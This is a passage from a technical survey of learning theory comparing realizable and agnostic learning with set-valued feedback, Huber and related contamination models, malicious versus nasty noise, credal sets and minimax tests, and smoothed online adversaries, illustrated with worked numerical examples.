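3. Double the weight of every remaining hypothesis that excludes ŷ, because the answer was a mistake if that hypothesis is true.

Doubling adds the weight of the hypotheses that allow y but not ŷ. Discarding removes at least the weight of those that allow ŷ but not y. The weight removed is at least the weight added, because the hypotheses that allow ŷ had the largest total weight. So the total weight never exceeds n. After M mistakes the true hypothesis has weight 2^M, so M ≤ log₂ n.

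The class that forces n − 1 mistakes in Kosoy's setting can be learned without mistakes here, because the label 1 is valid on every input under every hypothesis. Pour and colleagues prove that a learner can avoid all mistakes exactly when, for each input, some label is valid under every hypothesis. The two settings therefore differ greatly in difficulty even when the class is the same and one of its hypotheses is true, so a comparison between true and false hypotheses has to stay within one setting.

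### Linear regret with three hypotheses

Pour and colleagues make that comparison with a very small class. There is only one input, and there are three labels. Each hypothesis excludes one label:

h₁ = {2, 3}, h₂ = {1, 3}, h₃ = {1, 2}.

If one of them is true, the learner makes at most one mistake. It answers arbitrarily in the first round, sees a valid label, and repeats that label forever.

If none has to be true, regret is the learner's expected number of mistakes minus the number of rounds in which the best hypothesis differs from S_t. Under mistake-unknown feedback the adversary can force a regret of at least T/9:

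1. It draws the label y_t that it will show uniformly from 1, 2 and 3 in every round.
2. Knowing the learner's algorithm, it finds the label k that the learner will give most often on average. The learner gives this label in at least T/3 rounds in expectation.
3. Whenever y_t = k, it makes k the only valid label. In all other rounds, the two other labels are valid, so S_t = h_k.

The shown label is always valid, as the rules require. When the learner answers k, it is wrong with probability 2/3, because k is valid only if the adversary happened to draw it. When it gives another answer, it is wrong with probability 1/3. If it answers k in exactly a third of the rounds, its expected number of mistakes is

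(T/3) · (2/3) + (2T/3) · (1/3) = 4T/9,

and answering k more often only increases this. The hypothesis h_k differs from S_t only when y_t = k, which happens in T/3 rounds on average. The difference is T/9.

The construction works because the learner sees the same stream of random labels whichever k the adversary picks, so it cannot learn k from them. It can do no better than spread its answers evenly, which makes it wrong in four rounds out of nine, whichever of the three values k takes. Anyone who knew k could answer with a label other than k and be wrong only a third of the time. In the realizable case, the shown labels are informative because the true hypothesis connects them with the valid labels that the learner does not see.

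The same construction can also give a best hypothesis that fails less than a third of the time. With ten labels and ten hypotheses that each exclude one label, the best hypothesis fails in 10% of rounds and the learner fails in at least 18%. If one of the hypotheses were true, the learner would again make at most one mistake in total.

This is also why realizable learners do not turn into agnostic ones here. The reduction of Hopkins and colleagues ends by choosing the candidate with the fewest mistakes on labelled examples, but a learner that sees only one valid label per example cannot count a candidate's mistakes. It could count how often a hypothesis excludes the shown label, but hypotheses that allow too many labels would do well on that count. Pour and colleagues criticise an earlier definition of regret for this reason.

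Their own benchmark favours the learner, since it counts a hypothesis as wrong even when every label it allows is valid but it omits some. They also considered counting a hypothesis as wrong only if it allows an invalid label. Suppose there are 100 labels and two hypotheses, {1} and {2}. The adversary secretly sets b to 1 or 2. In each round the valid labels are b and a random label from 3 to 100, and the adversary shows only the random one. Under this second criterion the hypothesis {b} is never wrong, yet the learner fails at least half the time on average. So a true and useful hypothesis can be impossible to learn if it is unconnected to anything the learner observes. Partial realizability avoids this problem by requiring a law to constrain the observed outcomes, from which the learner can calculate its reward.

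### How much more feedback helps

The linear regret disappears once the learner finds out whether its own answer was valid. For finitely many labels, Pour and colleagues bound the regret under mistake-known feedback by a constant times

√(L_known · |Y| · T · log T),

where |Y| is the number of labels and L_known is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force in the realizable case with the same feedback. Their algorithm runs many copies of a realizable learner, each of which remembers only a few rounds and treats its own answers in them as mistakes. One of the copies makes at most L_known more mistakes than the best hypothesis. Since the learner finds out only whether the answer it actually gave was valid, it uses a bandit algorithm to choose among the copies.

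If the learner sees the whole set S_t, the factor |Y| disappears from the bound, and for some classes the regret stays constant. To achieve this, the learner gives each hypothesis an initial weight of 1 and draws each label with probability proportional to the total weight of the hypotheses that support it. After a mistake, it doubles the weight of every hypothesis whose output equals S_t, and after a valid answer, it halves the weight of every hypothesis whose output differs from S_t. The base-2 logarithm of a hypothesis's weight therefore always equals the learner's regret against it so far. For the three hypotheses above, the expected total weight never exceeds its initial value of 3, so the regret is at most log₂ 3.

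The same argument gives a bound of log₂ n for any class of n hypotheses that overlap enough, meaning that for every input x and every pair h and h′, the number of labels in h′(x) but not in h(x) is at most half the number in h(x). With single labels, regret of order √T is unavoidable. Constant regret is possible here partly because the benchmark is lenient. In a round where S_t matches none of the hypotheses, they all count as wrong, but the learner may still give a valid answer.

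The table compares the three kinds of feedback for the class of three hypotheses. The regret figures are worst cases over a million rounds.

| Feedback | Mistakes if a hypothesis is true | Regret if none has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label | at most 1 | at least 111,000 |
| One valid label, and whether the answer was valid | at most 1 | at most about 17,500 |
| All valid labels | at most 1 | at most 1.6 |

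A true hypothesis therefore helps most when the learner cannot observe the mistakes it is judged on. In the first row, no agnostic method can replace it, because it provides an otherwise missing connection between the observations and the mistakes. In the other rows, the learner can measure its own performance, so a true hypothesis gives less of an advantage.

The linear lower bound does not carry over to bandits, because a bandit player sees the reward after every pull. With three levers and a million rounds, standard algorithms have a regret in hindsight on the order of 1,700, and they do not need a true hypothesis. Mistake-known feedback is the closest of the three to a bandit, but it still shows the learner a valid label that it did not have to find itself. Pour and colleagues set aside the case in which the learner learns only whether its answer was valid, because an adversary could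 then make it fail many times on a single input. The logarithmic mistake bounds do not transfer to robust bandits either, where the bounds are on regret against the maximin value, not on the number of mistakes.

Both problems get harder as the number of possible answers increases. The mistake-known bound grows with the square root of the number of labels, as bandit regret does with the number of levers.

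## Huber contamination and its variants

Agnostic learning gives up the assumption that some hypothesis is true. Robust statistics keeps it, but only for most of the data. In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model in which the learner receives independent draws from

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P belongs to the hypothesis class, Q can be any distribution at all, and ε is the contaminated fraction. Each observation comes from P with probability 1 − ε and from Q otherwise, and the learner does not see which. Its task is to estimate P, or some feature of P such as the mean. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, mention equipment failures, mistyped entries and overlooked groups of patients as sources of such outliers. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, give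 the example of an election poll in which some voters hide their intentions.

### A coin with one corrupt toss in ten

Let ε = 0.1, and let P be a coin that lands heads with probability p. Contamination lowers the overall chance of heads most when Q always gives tails, and raises it most when Q always gives heads. The observable chance can therefore lie anywhere in

[0.9p, 0.9p + 0.1],

which is [0.45, 0.55] for a fair coin. If p is 0.6 and Q always gives tails, the chance of heads is 0.54. But a fair coin also yields 0.54 if Q gives heads 90% of the time, since 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54. The tosses have exactly the same distribution in both cases, so no number of them can reveal which coin produced them.

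This can happen to any two coins whose biases differ by at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. More generally, two members of a class can produce identical data whenever their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, is at most ε/(1 − ε). Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, derive a general lower bound from this fact. For any quantity the learner wants to estimate, the worst-case error is at least of the order of the largest difference in that quantity between two members this close. For the coin, that means an error of order ε even with unlimited data.

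A learner that knows ε can reach this limit. If the long-run frequency of heads is 0.54, then p lies between 0.44/0.9 ≈ 0.489 and 0.54/0.9 = 0.6, and the midpoint of this interval is wrong by at most 0.056. The plain frequency can be wrong by up to 0.1, but using it doesn't require knowing ε. Bateni and Dalalyan prove that with k outcomes and n observations, the best possible error in total variation is of order √(k/n) + ε, and that plain frequencies achieve it. For 10,000 coin tosses, the first term is about 0.014, so most of the error comes from the contamination.

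The learner cannot determine ε from the data, because an uncontaminated coin with p = 0.54 would also give 54% heads. This matters because a slight rise in ε can sharply increase the number of observations needed to tell two known distributions apart, as Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*. Without contamination, telling apart two coins with biases of 0.5 and 0.62 takes on the order of 1/0.12², or about 70, tosses. With ε = 0.1, the observable probabilities of heads can be as close as 0.55 and 0.558, and the number rises to about 16,000. With ε = 0.11, the two ranges overlap and no number of tosses is enough. Vallinayagam and colleagues also construct cases in which a test designed for a slightly smaller ε than the true one becomes useless as the number of observations grows.

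### Removing data, and choosing which data to corrupt

Huber's adversary can only add outliers. Under *subtractive contamination*, the adversary removes up to a fraction ε of the distribution and rescales the rest, as when people with a certain opinion do not return a questionnaire. Under *total-variation contamination*, the data may come from any distribution within distance ε of P, so the adversary can both add and remove. This model includes the other two, neither of which includes the other. For example, if an outcome has probability 0.01 and ε = 0.1, adding data can raise its probability to 0.109 but cannot eliminate it, while removing data can eliminate it but can raise its probability only to about 0.011.

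For the coin with ε = 0.1, the three models give the following figures.

| Contamination | Observable chance of heads for a fair coin | Largest difference between two coins that can look identical |
|---|---|---|
| Subtractive | 0.444 to 0.556 | 0.1 |
| Huber | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.111 |
| Total-variation | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 |

In all three models the adversary is *oblivious*, meaning it must commit to its choice before the sample is drawn. An *adaptive* adversary sees the sample first. In the strongest version, it inspects n clean observations and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) calls this strong contamination.

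When the task is only to distinguish two known distributions, these differences amount to a change in ε. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that total-variation contamination at level ε requires at most a constant factor more observations than Huber contamination at level 2ε. Making the adversary adaptive has no more effect than raising ε by an arbitrarily small percentage.

Other tasks are much harder against an adaptive adversary. Suppose a learner sees numbers drawn uniformly from an unknown set and wants to estimate the set's size, mainly from how often numbers repeat. If the set has a million members, 10,000 draws will contain about 50 repeats, and if it has four million, about 12. An adaptive adversary who may delete 1% of the draws can delete every repeat, which makes samples from the two sets look alike. Blanc and Valiant (2026) prove in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries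 are equivalent* that for numbers between 1 and m, about √m observations suffice against oblivious removal, but about m are needed against adaptive removal, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Blanc and Valiant's main theorem limits how much worse an adaptive adversary can be than an oblivious one. Given an algorithm that needs n observations against an oblivious adversary, the learner asks for a much larger sample and runs the algorithm on n observations chosen from it at random. They show that this subsampling brings every adaptive corruption close to a random choice among oblivious corruptions, and an algorithm that withstands each of those also withstands a random choice among them. For example, suppose an adaptive adversary may change half the tosses of a fair coin. After seeing the tosses, the adversary can make them all heads or all tails, whichever takes fewer changes. No single oblivious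 corruption has this effect, but a random choice between two does.

The larger sample has size on the order of n⁴(ln v)²/δ⁴, where v is the number of values to which the adversary could change an observation, and δ is the acceptable change in the algorithm's probability of success. For n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is 10¹² before multiplying by (ln v)². The theorem therefore establishes what is possible in principle, but its bound is of little practical use.

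### The mean of a normal distribution

A coin toss counts as 0 or 1, so a single corrupt toss has little effect on the average. On an unbounded scale, one reading of 1,000,000 among 1,000 readings near zero moves the average to about 1,000 but hardly moves the median. Suppose P is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, ε is 0.1, and data are unlimited. The worst Q places all outliers on one side. This shifts the median to the point below which 0.5/0.9, or 55.6%, of the clean distribution lies, which is 0.14 from the mean. No estimator can guarantee a smaller error, because two normal distributions with means 0.28 apart have a total variation distance of 1/9 and can produce identical data after contamination.

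In many dimensions the obvious extension of the median works badly. If the learner takes the median of each coordinate separately, every coordinate can be wrong by 0.14, which adds up to a distance of 1.4 in 100 dimensions. *Tukey's median* avoids this by looking at the data from every direction. The depth of a point is the smallest share of observations that lie on one side of any flat surface through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. Chen and colleagues prove that, for ε below 1/5, its squared error in d dimensions is with high probability at most of order

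max { d/n, ε² },

and that no estimator can achieve a better order. With d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the two terms are equal at n = 40,000. Beyond that, more data no longer improve the bound.

Tukey's median is NP-hard to compute in general. For decades, every known efficient method could tolerate only a negligible fraction of outliers in high dimensions. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for estimating an unknown mean, with error proportional to ε in any dimension, even if the adversary sees the data before adding outliers. The algorithm limits the influence of outliers by using the fact that a clean observation may lie far from the mean in one direction but rarely in many perpendicular directions at once. The result may not extend to an adversary who can also remove data. For that case, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart had shown that a broad class of efficient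 algorithms cannot reduce the error below order ε√log(1/ε).

These figures also depend on P being normal. If the learner knows only that P has a standard deviation of at most 1, the unavoidable error rises from order ε to order √ε, or from 0.01 to 0.1 when ε = 0.01. The error is larger because a distribution can place 1% of its probability ten standard deviations from the centre, which shifts the mean by 0.1 while adding only about 1 to the variance. An adversary can add or remove that 1% undetected.

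### A rate for any class

Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, asked whether one formula covers all such problems. Let M(δ) be the smallest number of distributions such that every member of the class lies within a distance δ of one of them. Under mild conditions, the best possible squared error in total variation is of order

max { min over δ of [ln M(δ)/n + δ²], ε² }.

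The first term is the error without contamination. A finer list of candidates contains one closer to the truth, but choosing from a longer list is harder, and this term balances the two effects. Contamination matters only when ε² exceeds this term.

Harder problems therefore allow more outliers before the rate worsens, since their error on clean data is already larger. For a coin, the first term is of order 1/n, so a million tosses can include about 1,000 corrupt ones. For a moderately smooth probability density on the interval from 0 to 1, the first term is of order n^(−2/3), so a million observations can include about 10,000 outliers.

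The estimator that achieves this rate compares every pair of candidates on the list. For each pair, it finds the event whose probability differs most between the two candidates, and chooses the candidate whose probability for that event is closer to the observed frequency. The estimate is the candidate chosen most often. The standard likelihood-ratio test multiplies one factor per observation, so a single outlier that is nearly impossible under one candidate can outweigh thousands of other observations. This estimator counts each observation only once in each comparison, and it doesn't require the learner to know ε.

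### Fitting all the data or only the clean part

Diakonikolas and Kane point out that an agnostic learner has to fit all the data, while a robust learner has to fit only the uncorrupted part. When the goal is to estimate a mean, the difference can be huge. If 99% of the data have a mean of 0 and 1% lie at 1,000, the mean of the whole distribution is 10. Which mean is right depends on what the learner wants to know. Someone estimating the average insurance claim may need the 10, since rare large claims are real, but someone whose sensor occasionally fails needs the 0. When error is measured in total variation, the difference is minor, because the contaminated distribution is always within ε of the clean one.

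In classification, agnostic learning corresponds to an adversary who changes labels but not inputs. If the best classifier has an error rate of 10%, we can regard it as the truth and the 10% of labels it gets wrong as corrupt. A learner with the same error rate on the noisy labels may still disagree with the best classifier on up to 20% of inputs.

Learning theorists also study two adversaries who can change the inputs. Under *malicious noise*, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985, each example has probability ε of being given to the adversary, who may replace it. Under *nasty noise*, the adversary sees the whole sample and chooses which examples to replace. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) notes that a learner can tolerate malicious noise only at a rate on the order of the error it accepts. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain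 in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that, for any class meeting some mild conditions, the lowest error a deterministic classifier can guarantee is ε/(1 − ε) under malicious noise and 2ε under nasty noise.

With ε = 0.1 these errors are 0.111 and 0.2, the same as for Huber and total-variation contamination of a coin, and for much the same reason. Suppose two classifiers disagree only on one input, which has probability 1/9. Under malicious noise, clean examples of this input make up 0.9 × 1/9, or 10%, of the sample. The adversary can fill its 10% with copies of the input that have the wrong label. Both labels are then equally common whichever classifier is true, and a learner that picks the wrong one has an error of 1/9. Under nasty noise the input can have probability 0.2, because the adversary only has to relabel half of the input's examples. A deterministic classifier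 has to choose one of the labels, whereas an estimate of a coin's bias can lie halfway between the two possibilities.

With unlimited computing time, the same classes are learnable under malicious and nasty noise, since the learner can search the whole class for the classifier that fits the sample best. Blanc and colleagues find that very little changes when the learner must be efficient, if it must also succeed for every distribution of inputs. An efficient learner with an error of 1/9 under malicious noise at rate 0.1 can be turned into an efficient learner with an error of about 0.2 under nasty noise at the same rate.

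If the learner has to succeed only for one fixed distribution of inputs, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. If one-way functions exist, as is standard to assume in cryptography, there is a class that an efficient algorithm learns accurately despite malicious noise at some rate, while nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate keeps every efficient algorithm below 51% accuracy. The gap is limited for algorithms that ignore contradictory examples, in which the same input appears with both labels. If such an algorithm withstands malicious noise at some rate, an efficient learner can withstand nasty noise at any rate below half of that. Contradictions help under malicious noise because they show where the adversary has acted.

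### Learnable distributions that are not robustly learnable

The equivalence of realizable and agnostic learning for binary classifiers breaks down when the learner has to estimate a whole distribution, as Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) prove in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*. Their counterexample is a class whose members each contain a point that identifies them. A typical member has three parts:

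- With probability 0.9 it returns a fixed point that many members share.
- With probability 0.099 it returns a random element of some finite set of numbers, which can be any finite set.
- With probability 0.001 it returns a label that names this set.

A learner only has to wait for the label, which identifies the distribution exactly. It has a more than 99% chance of seeing the label within 5,000 observations. Other members of the class have rarer labels, but they return the shared point more often. When the label is too rare to wait for, the learner can answer "always the shared point" and be nearly right.

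Suppose an adversary removes the label, which is only 0.1% of the distribution. The learner then has to work out the set from its elements, and the set may be so large that no element ever appears twice. In that case the learner cannot tell a set from a random half of it, and for some sets its error will probably exceed 0.012, twelve times the fraction removed, however many observations it has. The ratio is larger for members with rarer labels, so no guarantee of the form "error at most a constant times the contamination" can hold. Agnostic learning would require such a guarantee, so the class is not agnostically learnable either.

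Added data cannot do this kind of damage if the adversary is oblivious. Ben-David and colleagues prove that every learnable class remains learnable under Huber contamination, with an error of at most about 2ε. Their learner runs the original algorithm on every sufficiently large subset of the data, at least one of which is clean, then chooses among the results by comparing their predictions with observed frequencies. False labels only add wrong candidates to the list. The two kinds of contamination differ because the learner can try leaving out each part of its data but cannot try every observation that someone might have removed. The method takes far too long in practice, since 100 observations have about 1.7 × 10¹³ subsets of size 90.

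An adaptive adversary, which sees the sample before adding points to it, can defeat even this method. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) proves that the same class is not robustly learnable against such an adversary. Suppose that removing a few points from each of two samples would make them identical. An adversary who can only add points can also make them identical, by adding to each sample the points that only the other contains.

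This doesn't contradict Blanc and Valiant, because the sample size in their theorem grows with the number of values an outlier can take, and that number is infinite here. Lechner and colleagues call the problem somewhat contrived. Familiar classes, such as normal distributions with a known variance, remain learnable even when an adaptive adversary can replace data.

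## Contamination neighbourhoods compared with imprecise laws

In Huber's model, the *contamination neighbourhood* of a clean distribution P is the set of all mixtures (1 − ε)P + εQ, where ε is a fixed fraction and Q can be any distribution. This set is convex, because mixing two of its members only mixes their Qs. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) credits Wasserman and Kadane with the proof that it is a credal set. Walley calls it the *linear-vacuous mixture* because it combines the single distribution P with the vacuous set of all distributions.

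Its lower expectation has a simple formula:

E̲[f] = (1 − ε) · E_P[f] + ε · min f.

The clean part contributes its ordinary expectation, and the worst Q puts all its probability on the outcome where f is smallest. For a fair coin with ε = 0.1, the lower expectation of a bet that pays 1 on heads is 0.45, and it is the same for a bet that pays 1 on tails.

A contaminated hypothesis is one kind of imprecise law. If an ordinary hypothesis assigns the distribution P_a to action a, its contaminated version assigns the neighbourhood of P_a. When contamination could make any action pay 0, the maximin value is 1 − ε times the best clean expected reward, so the best action stays the same. The best action can change if the player can decline to play and collect 0.47 for certain. With ε = 0.1, a lever with a clean chance of 0.5 guarantees an expected reward of only 0.45, so declining is better.

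The formula is useless if f has no minimum. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Berrett and colleagues, 2026) deals with this problem for losses, where the worst case is a maximum. It uses data to find a bounded region that contains most of the clean distribution, allows contamination only inside that region, and limits the contribution from outside it separately. With 1,000 observations set aside for this step and 95% confidence, the highest probability the method can certify for the region is about 95.7%.

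Subtractive and total-variation contamination give sets related to Huber's. The worst-case subtractive adversary deletes the ε share of the clean distribution with the highest rewards, while the worst-case total-variation adversary moves that share to the outcome with the lowest reward. All three neighbourhoods are credal sets, so each can serve as a law.

### Testing one set against another

Statisticians had a theory of tests between such sets long before anyone used them as hypotheses for a learner. In 1965, Huber showed how best to decide between two contamination neighbourhoods. His version of the likelihood-ratio test keeps each observation's factor between two limits, which bounds the influence of any single outlier. As Chen, Gao and Ren point out, the limits depend on ε, which cannot be determined from the data.

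*Minimax Tests and the Neyman-Pearson Lemma for Capacities* (Huber and Strassen, 1973) generalised this result. For suitable pairs of sets, the test with the best worst-case performance is an ordinary likelihood-ratio test between one fixed representative of each set. For the earlier coins, with clean chances of heads of 0.5 and 0.62, the representatives are the two closest observable chances, 0.55 and 0.558. The review *Minimax Robust Detection* (2021) notes that this pair depends only on the sets, not on the costs of the different errors.

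The condition concerns the upper probability v(A), the largest probability that any member of the set gives to an event A. It requires

v(A or B) + v(A and B) ≤ v(A) + v(B)

for all events A and B, and the set must contain every distribution that respects these upper probabilities. Huber and Strassen found that all the neighbourhoods in common use satisfy the condition, and that it is in a certain sense also necessary.

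Some sets that are not neighbourhoods of any distribution also satisfy the condition. *Robust Likelihood Ratio Tests for Incomplete Economic Models* (2019) applies the theory to economic models that predict a set of possible outcomes but not which one will be selected. The even-bits law satisfies the condition too. In a test against independent fair bits, the law's representative gives 00 and 11 a probability of 1/2 each. Each equal pair then doubles the likelihood ratio in favour of the law, so the ratio is 1,024 after ten equal pairs, and a single unequal pair reduces it to zero.

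But many laws fail the condition. Suppose the outcome is 0, 1 or 2, and a law requires only that the mean be 1. Bounds on the probabilities of events cannot express this requirement. For example, the distribution that gives 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each stays within every upper probability of the law, but its mean is 0.5. Kosoy's linear laws fix expected outcomes in this way, so Huber and Strassen's theorem does not in general provide a test to distinguish between them.

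The original theory of contamination neighbourhoods assumes independent observations, whereas an environment may satisfy an imprecise law while reacting to everything that has happened. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) narrows this gap by describing sequential tests that remain valid when the contamination adapts to the past.

### A ball of known radius

A contamination neighbourhood is a ball around one fully specified distribution of the data, the clean distribution. Each member gives every event at least 1 − ε times its clean probability, and any two members are within a total variation distance of ε of each other. An imprecise law can leave a variable entirely unconstrained, in which case the total variation distance between its members can be as large as 1, the maximum.

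An environment that always produces the pair 00 and one that always produces 11 both obey the even-bits law, but their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. A Huber neighbourhood with ε below 1 cannot contain both, because it contains the distribution that always gives 00 only if its clean distribution also always gives 00, and likewise for 11.

A total-variation ball can contain both environments if its radius is at least 0.5, but a ball that large also contains distributions that break the rule. In the earlier game, where each correctly guessed bit earns 0.5, guessing 0 and then repeating the first bit earns 1 on 00 and 0.5 on 11. If the ball has radius 0.5 and is centred on the distribution that gives 00 and 11 equal probability, the adversary can move all the probability of 00 to 10, on which both guesses are wrong. The guaranteed reward then falls from 0.5 under the law to 0.25,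 and no other action guarantees more over this ball.

One could instead combine several neighbourhoods. *Credal Learning Theory* builds a credal set by contaminating one distribution for each of several training sets and taking all mixtures of the results. If the distributions are "always 00" and "always 11" and ε is zero, this yields exactly the even-bits law. But the number of distributions needed grows exponentially with the number of free bits in each round. With 20 free bits, each followed by its copy, about a million distributions are needed, although the law is still one short rule.

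Robust statistics also needs an assumption about the size of ε. A learner of laws can include the same hypothesis at several values of ε. If the best lever has a 0.8 chance of success without contamination, the versions with ε = 0, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 guarantee 0.8, 0.76, 0.72 and 0.64. These laws are nested, and a learner with low regret against all of them obtains the guarantee for the smallest of these values at which the law is true, without estimating ε.

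### Estimating the clean distribution or collecting rewards

That works because the learner's reward depends on what it observes. A robust statistician instead aims to recover P or some feature of it.

The earlier coin lands heads 54% of the time when ε is 0.1. Its clean chance of heads may be 0.5 or 0.6, and no amount of data can settle which. A learner that earns 1 for every head doesn't need to know. The contaminated version of "0.5" allows chances from 0.45 to 0.55, and that of "0.6" allows chances from 0.54 to 0.64. Both ranges contain 0.54, so both laws are true even though the hypotheses about the clean coin contradict each other. The second law gives the better guarantee, an expected 0.54 per toss.

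Chen, Koehler and colleagues (2020), in *Online and Distribution-Free Robustness*, call the two goals clean and dirty loss. They study learners that predict a number or choose an action in each round and receive corrupted feedback with probability ε. Even if the situation never changes, predicting the clean response is at least as hard as estimating a mean from contaminated data, so the total error must grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They contrast this with adversarial bandits, where the rewards may be much less regular but regret can still grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because it is measured on the rewards the learner observes.

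An example with two levers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each lever gives a reward with an observed probability of 0.45, and ε is 0.1. One lever may have a clean probability of 0.5, which contamination lowers, while the other has a clean probability of 0.389, which contamination raises. The data can't show which is which. A learner judged on clean rewards must therefore expect to lose about 0.056 per round in at least one of the two cases, or about 556 over 10,000 rounds. A learner judged on observed rewards expects 0.45 per round from either lever, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

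### Corruption before and after the decision

The reason to judge a learner on clean rewards is that the corruption may affect only the records. In *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022) give the example of a beekeeper who compares treatments against varroa mites by counting the dead mites by hand. A miscount changes the record but not the number of mites killed. Basu and colleagues therefore measure regret on the uncorrupted means, even for rounds where the learner saw a corrupted reward.

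Their algorithm's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds if the gap Δ between the best lever and the others is large enough. Specifically, Δ(1 − ε) − 2εσ must be positive, where σ is the standard deviation of the clean rewards. For a lever that pays about half the time, σ is about 0.5, so with ε = 0.1 the gap must exceed 0.111. Two contaminated coins can look identical below that same threshold, so the result does not contradict the linear loss in the example of the two levers.

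Basu and colleagues also mention hail and pest outbreaks as sources of corruption in agriculture. These fit the contamination model less well, because hail destroys the crop, and a farmer choosing between two crops has good reason to prefer the one that survives it. Such outliers, like the rare large insurance claims mentioned earlier, should count in the comparison.

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two fields by timing. In robust statistics, the data are corrupted before the decision, which is then judged on the clean distribution. In distributionally robust optimization, the data are clean but the environment may change after the decision, so the method chooses the decision whose worst expected loss over a set of distributions is smallest. For robust statistics, they instead propose choosing the decision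 and the distribution together to make the loss as small as possible.

Suppose a shop records a demand of 20 units on nine days and 200 on the tenth, and wants one number that minimises the squared error. If demand can take only these two values, and its distribution can differ from the data by at most 0.1 in total variation, the probability of 200 can be anywhere from 0 to 0.2.

- The plain average is 38.
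- The optimistic choice sets the probability of 200 to zero and gives 20, as if the tenth entry were a mistake.
- The pessimistic choice prepares for a probability of 0.2 and gives 56.

The data and the set of distributions are the same in all three cases. Blanchet and colleagues explain the difference by the order of moves. The statistician can try to undo the adversary's changes only if the adversary has already moved, because only then do the data contain traces of them. They also show that, with a suitable restriction on the candidate distributions, the optimistic rule estimates a mean about as accurately as possible under contamination. However, it is usually harder to compute because the joint minimisation is typically not convex.

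In learning with laws, the adversary selects the true law before the game begins but picks a distribution within it after seeing each action. The learner can therefore be optimistic about the law but must be pessimistic about the distribution within it.

Robust reinforcement learning usually follows distributionally robust optimization. Appel and Kosoy observe that most of this work assumes that the set of distributions for each state and action is a ball, and that the training data come from its centre. The centre represents a simulator, and the ball represents the physical world in which the trained agent will later operate. This requires a simulator that is accurate enough and simple enough to learn exactly. Appel and Kosoy drop both assumptions, since their learner collects its data in the same environment where it receives its rewards.

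The table follows one lever, with a clean chance of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, through the three arrangements.

| Setting | Source of the data | Source of the rewards that count | Value of a pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust statistics | altered process | clean process | 0.5, which the learner can estimate only to within 0.056 |
| Robust training in a simulator | clean process | altered process | at least 0.45 |
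| Learning with laws | altered process | altered process | at least 0.45, and visible in the learner's own record |

The choice of arrangement can reverse a decision. Suppose a second lever gives a reward with probability exactly 0.48 and nothing can corrupt it. Someone who knows both clean chances and cares about clean rewards should pull the first lever, but someone who needs a guarantee on the altered rewards should pull the second.

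The last two rows have the same guarantee, but an agent trained in a simulator must fix its level of caution beforehand. Chen, Berrett and colleagues also place the contamination after the decision. They assume no samples from the later environment, so they have to choose ε by validation on the available data. A learner of laws, by contrast, observes the altered lever's reward. If that reward turns out to be 0.55, the learner can act on a stricter true law in its class, one that guarantees more than 0.48, and return to the first lever.

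### Smoothed adversaries

Another credal set is important in online learning, where a learner predicts labels for a stream of inputs. An unrestricted adversary who chooses the inputs can make even simple classes unlearnable. A *smoothed* adversary must draw each input from a distribution that is not too concentrated. *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) defines a distribution as σ-smooth if its density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed base distribution μ. If μ is uniform over 100 inputs and σ is 0.1, no input can have a probability above 0.1, so the adversary must spread its choice over at least ten inputs. With σ = 1 the inputs are independent draws from μ, and as σ approaches zero the restriction disappears.

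σ-smoothness is equivalent to subtractive contamination, since a distribution is σ-smooth exactly when it can be obtained from μ by deleting a share 1 − σ and rescaling the rest. Robust statisticians usually consider small deletions, but here the adversary may delete 90%. In the theory of imprecise probability, the set of σ-smooth distributions is called the *pari-mutuel model*, which *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) places in one family with Huber's neighbourhood.

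Classifiers on the interval from 0 to 1 that answer 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it show why smoothness helps. An unrestricted adversary can force mistakes forever by choosing inputs from the stretch where the cut-off might still lie. If μ is uniform, σ is 0.1 and that stretch has length 0.001, a smoothed adversary's input falls there with probability at most 1%. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proves that regret against a smoothed adversary is nearly the same as in agnostic learning from independent examples, even if the adversary chooses each distribution after seeing the history.

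Kosoy and Pathak describe the smoothed adversary as a special case of their setting and name two differences. In smoothed online learning, the learner knows the credal set in advance, while a learner of laws has to discover it. Smoothed online learning also uses a stricter benchmark, the best hypothesis in hindsight rather than the maximin value. The first difference no longer always holds, because *Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning without Knowledge of the Base Measure* (2024) studies learners that do not know the base measure μ. Each possible μ then defines a separate law about the inputs, which brings the problem closer to partial realizability, although the benchmark is still the best hypothesis in hindsight.

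### Is contamination a special case of partial realizability?

Huber's model of how data arise is a special case of partial realizability. Each hypothesis in any ordinary class can be replaced with its contaminated version, which is an imprecise law. If the data come from a member of the original class with contamination ε, the environment satisfies one of these laws. This remains true even if the contaminating distribution Q changes from round to round in response to the learner, so the law is a weaker assumption than Huber's model.

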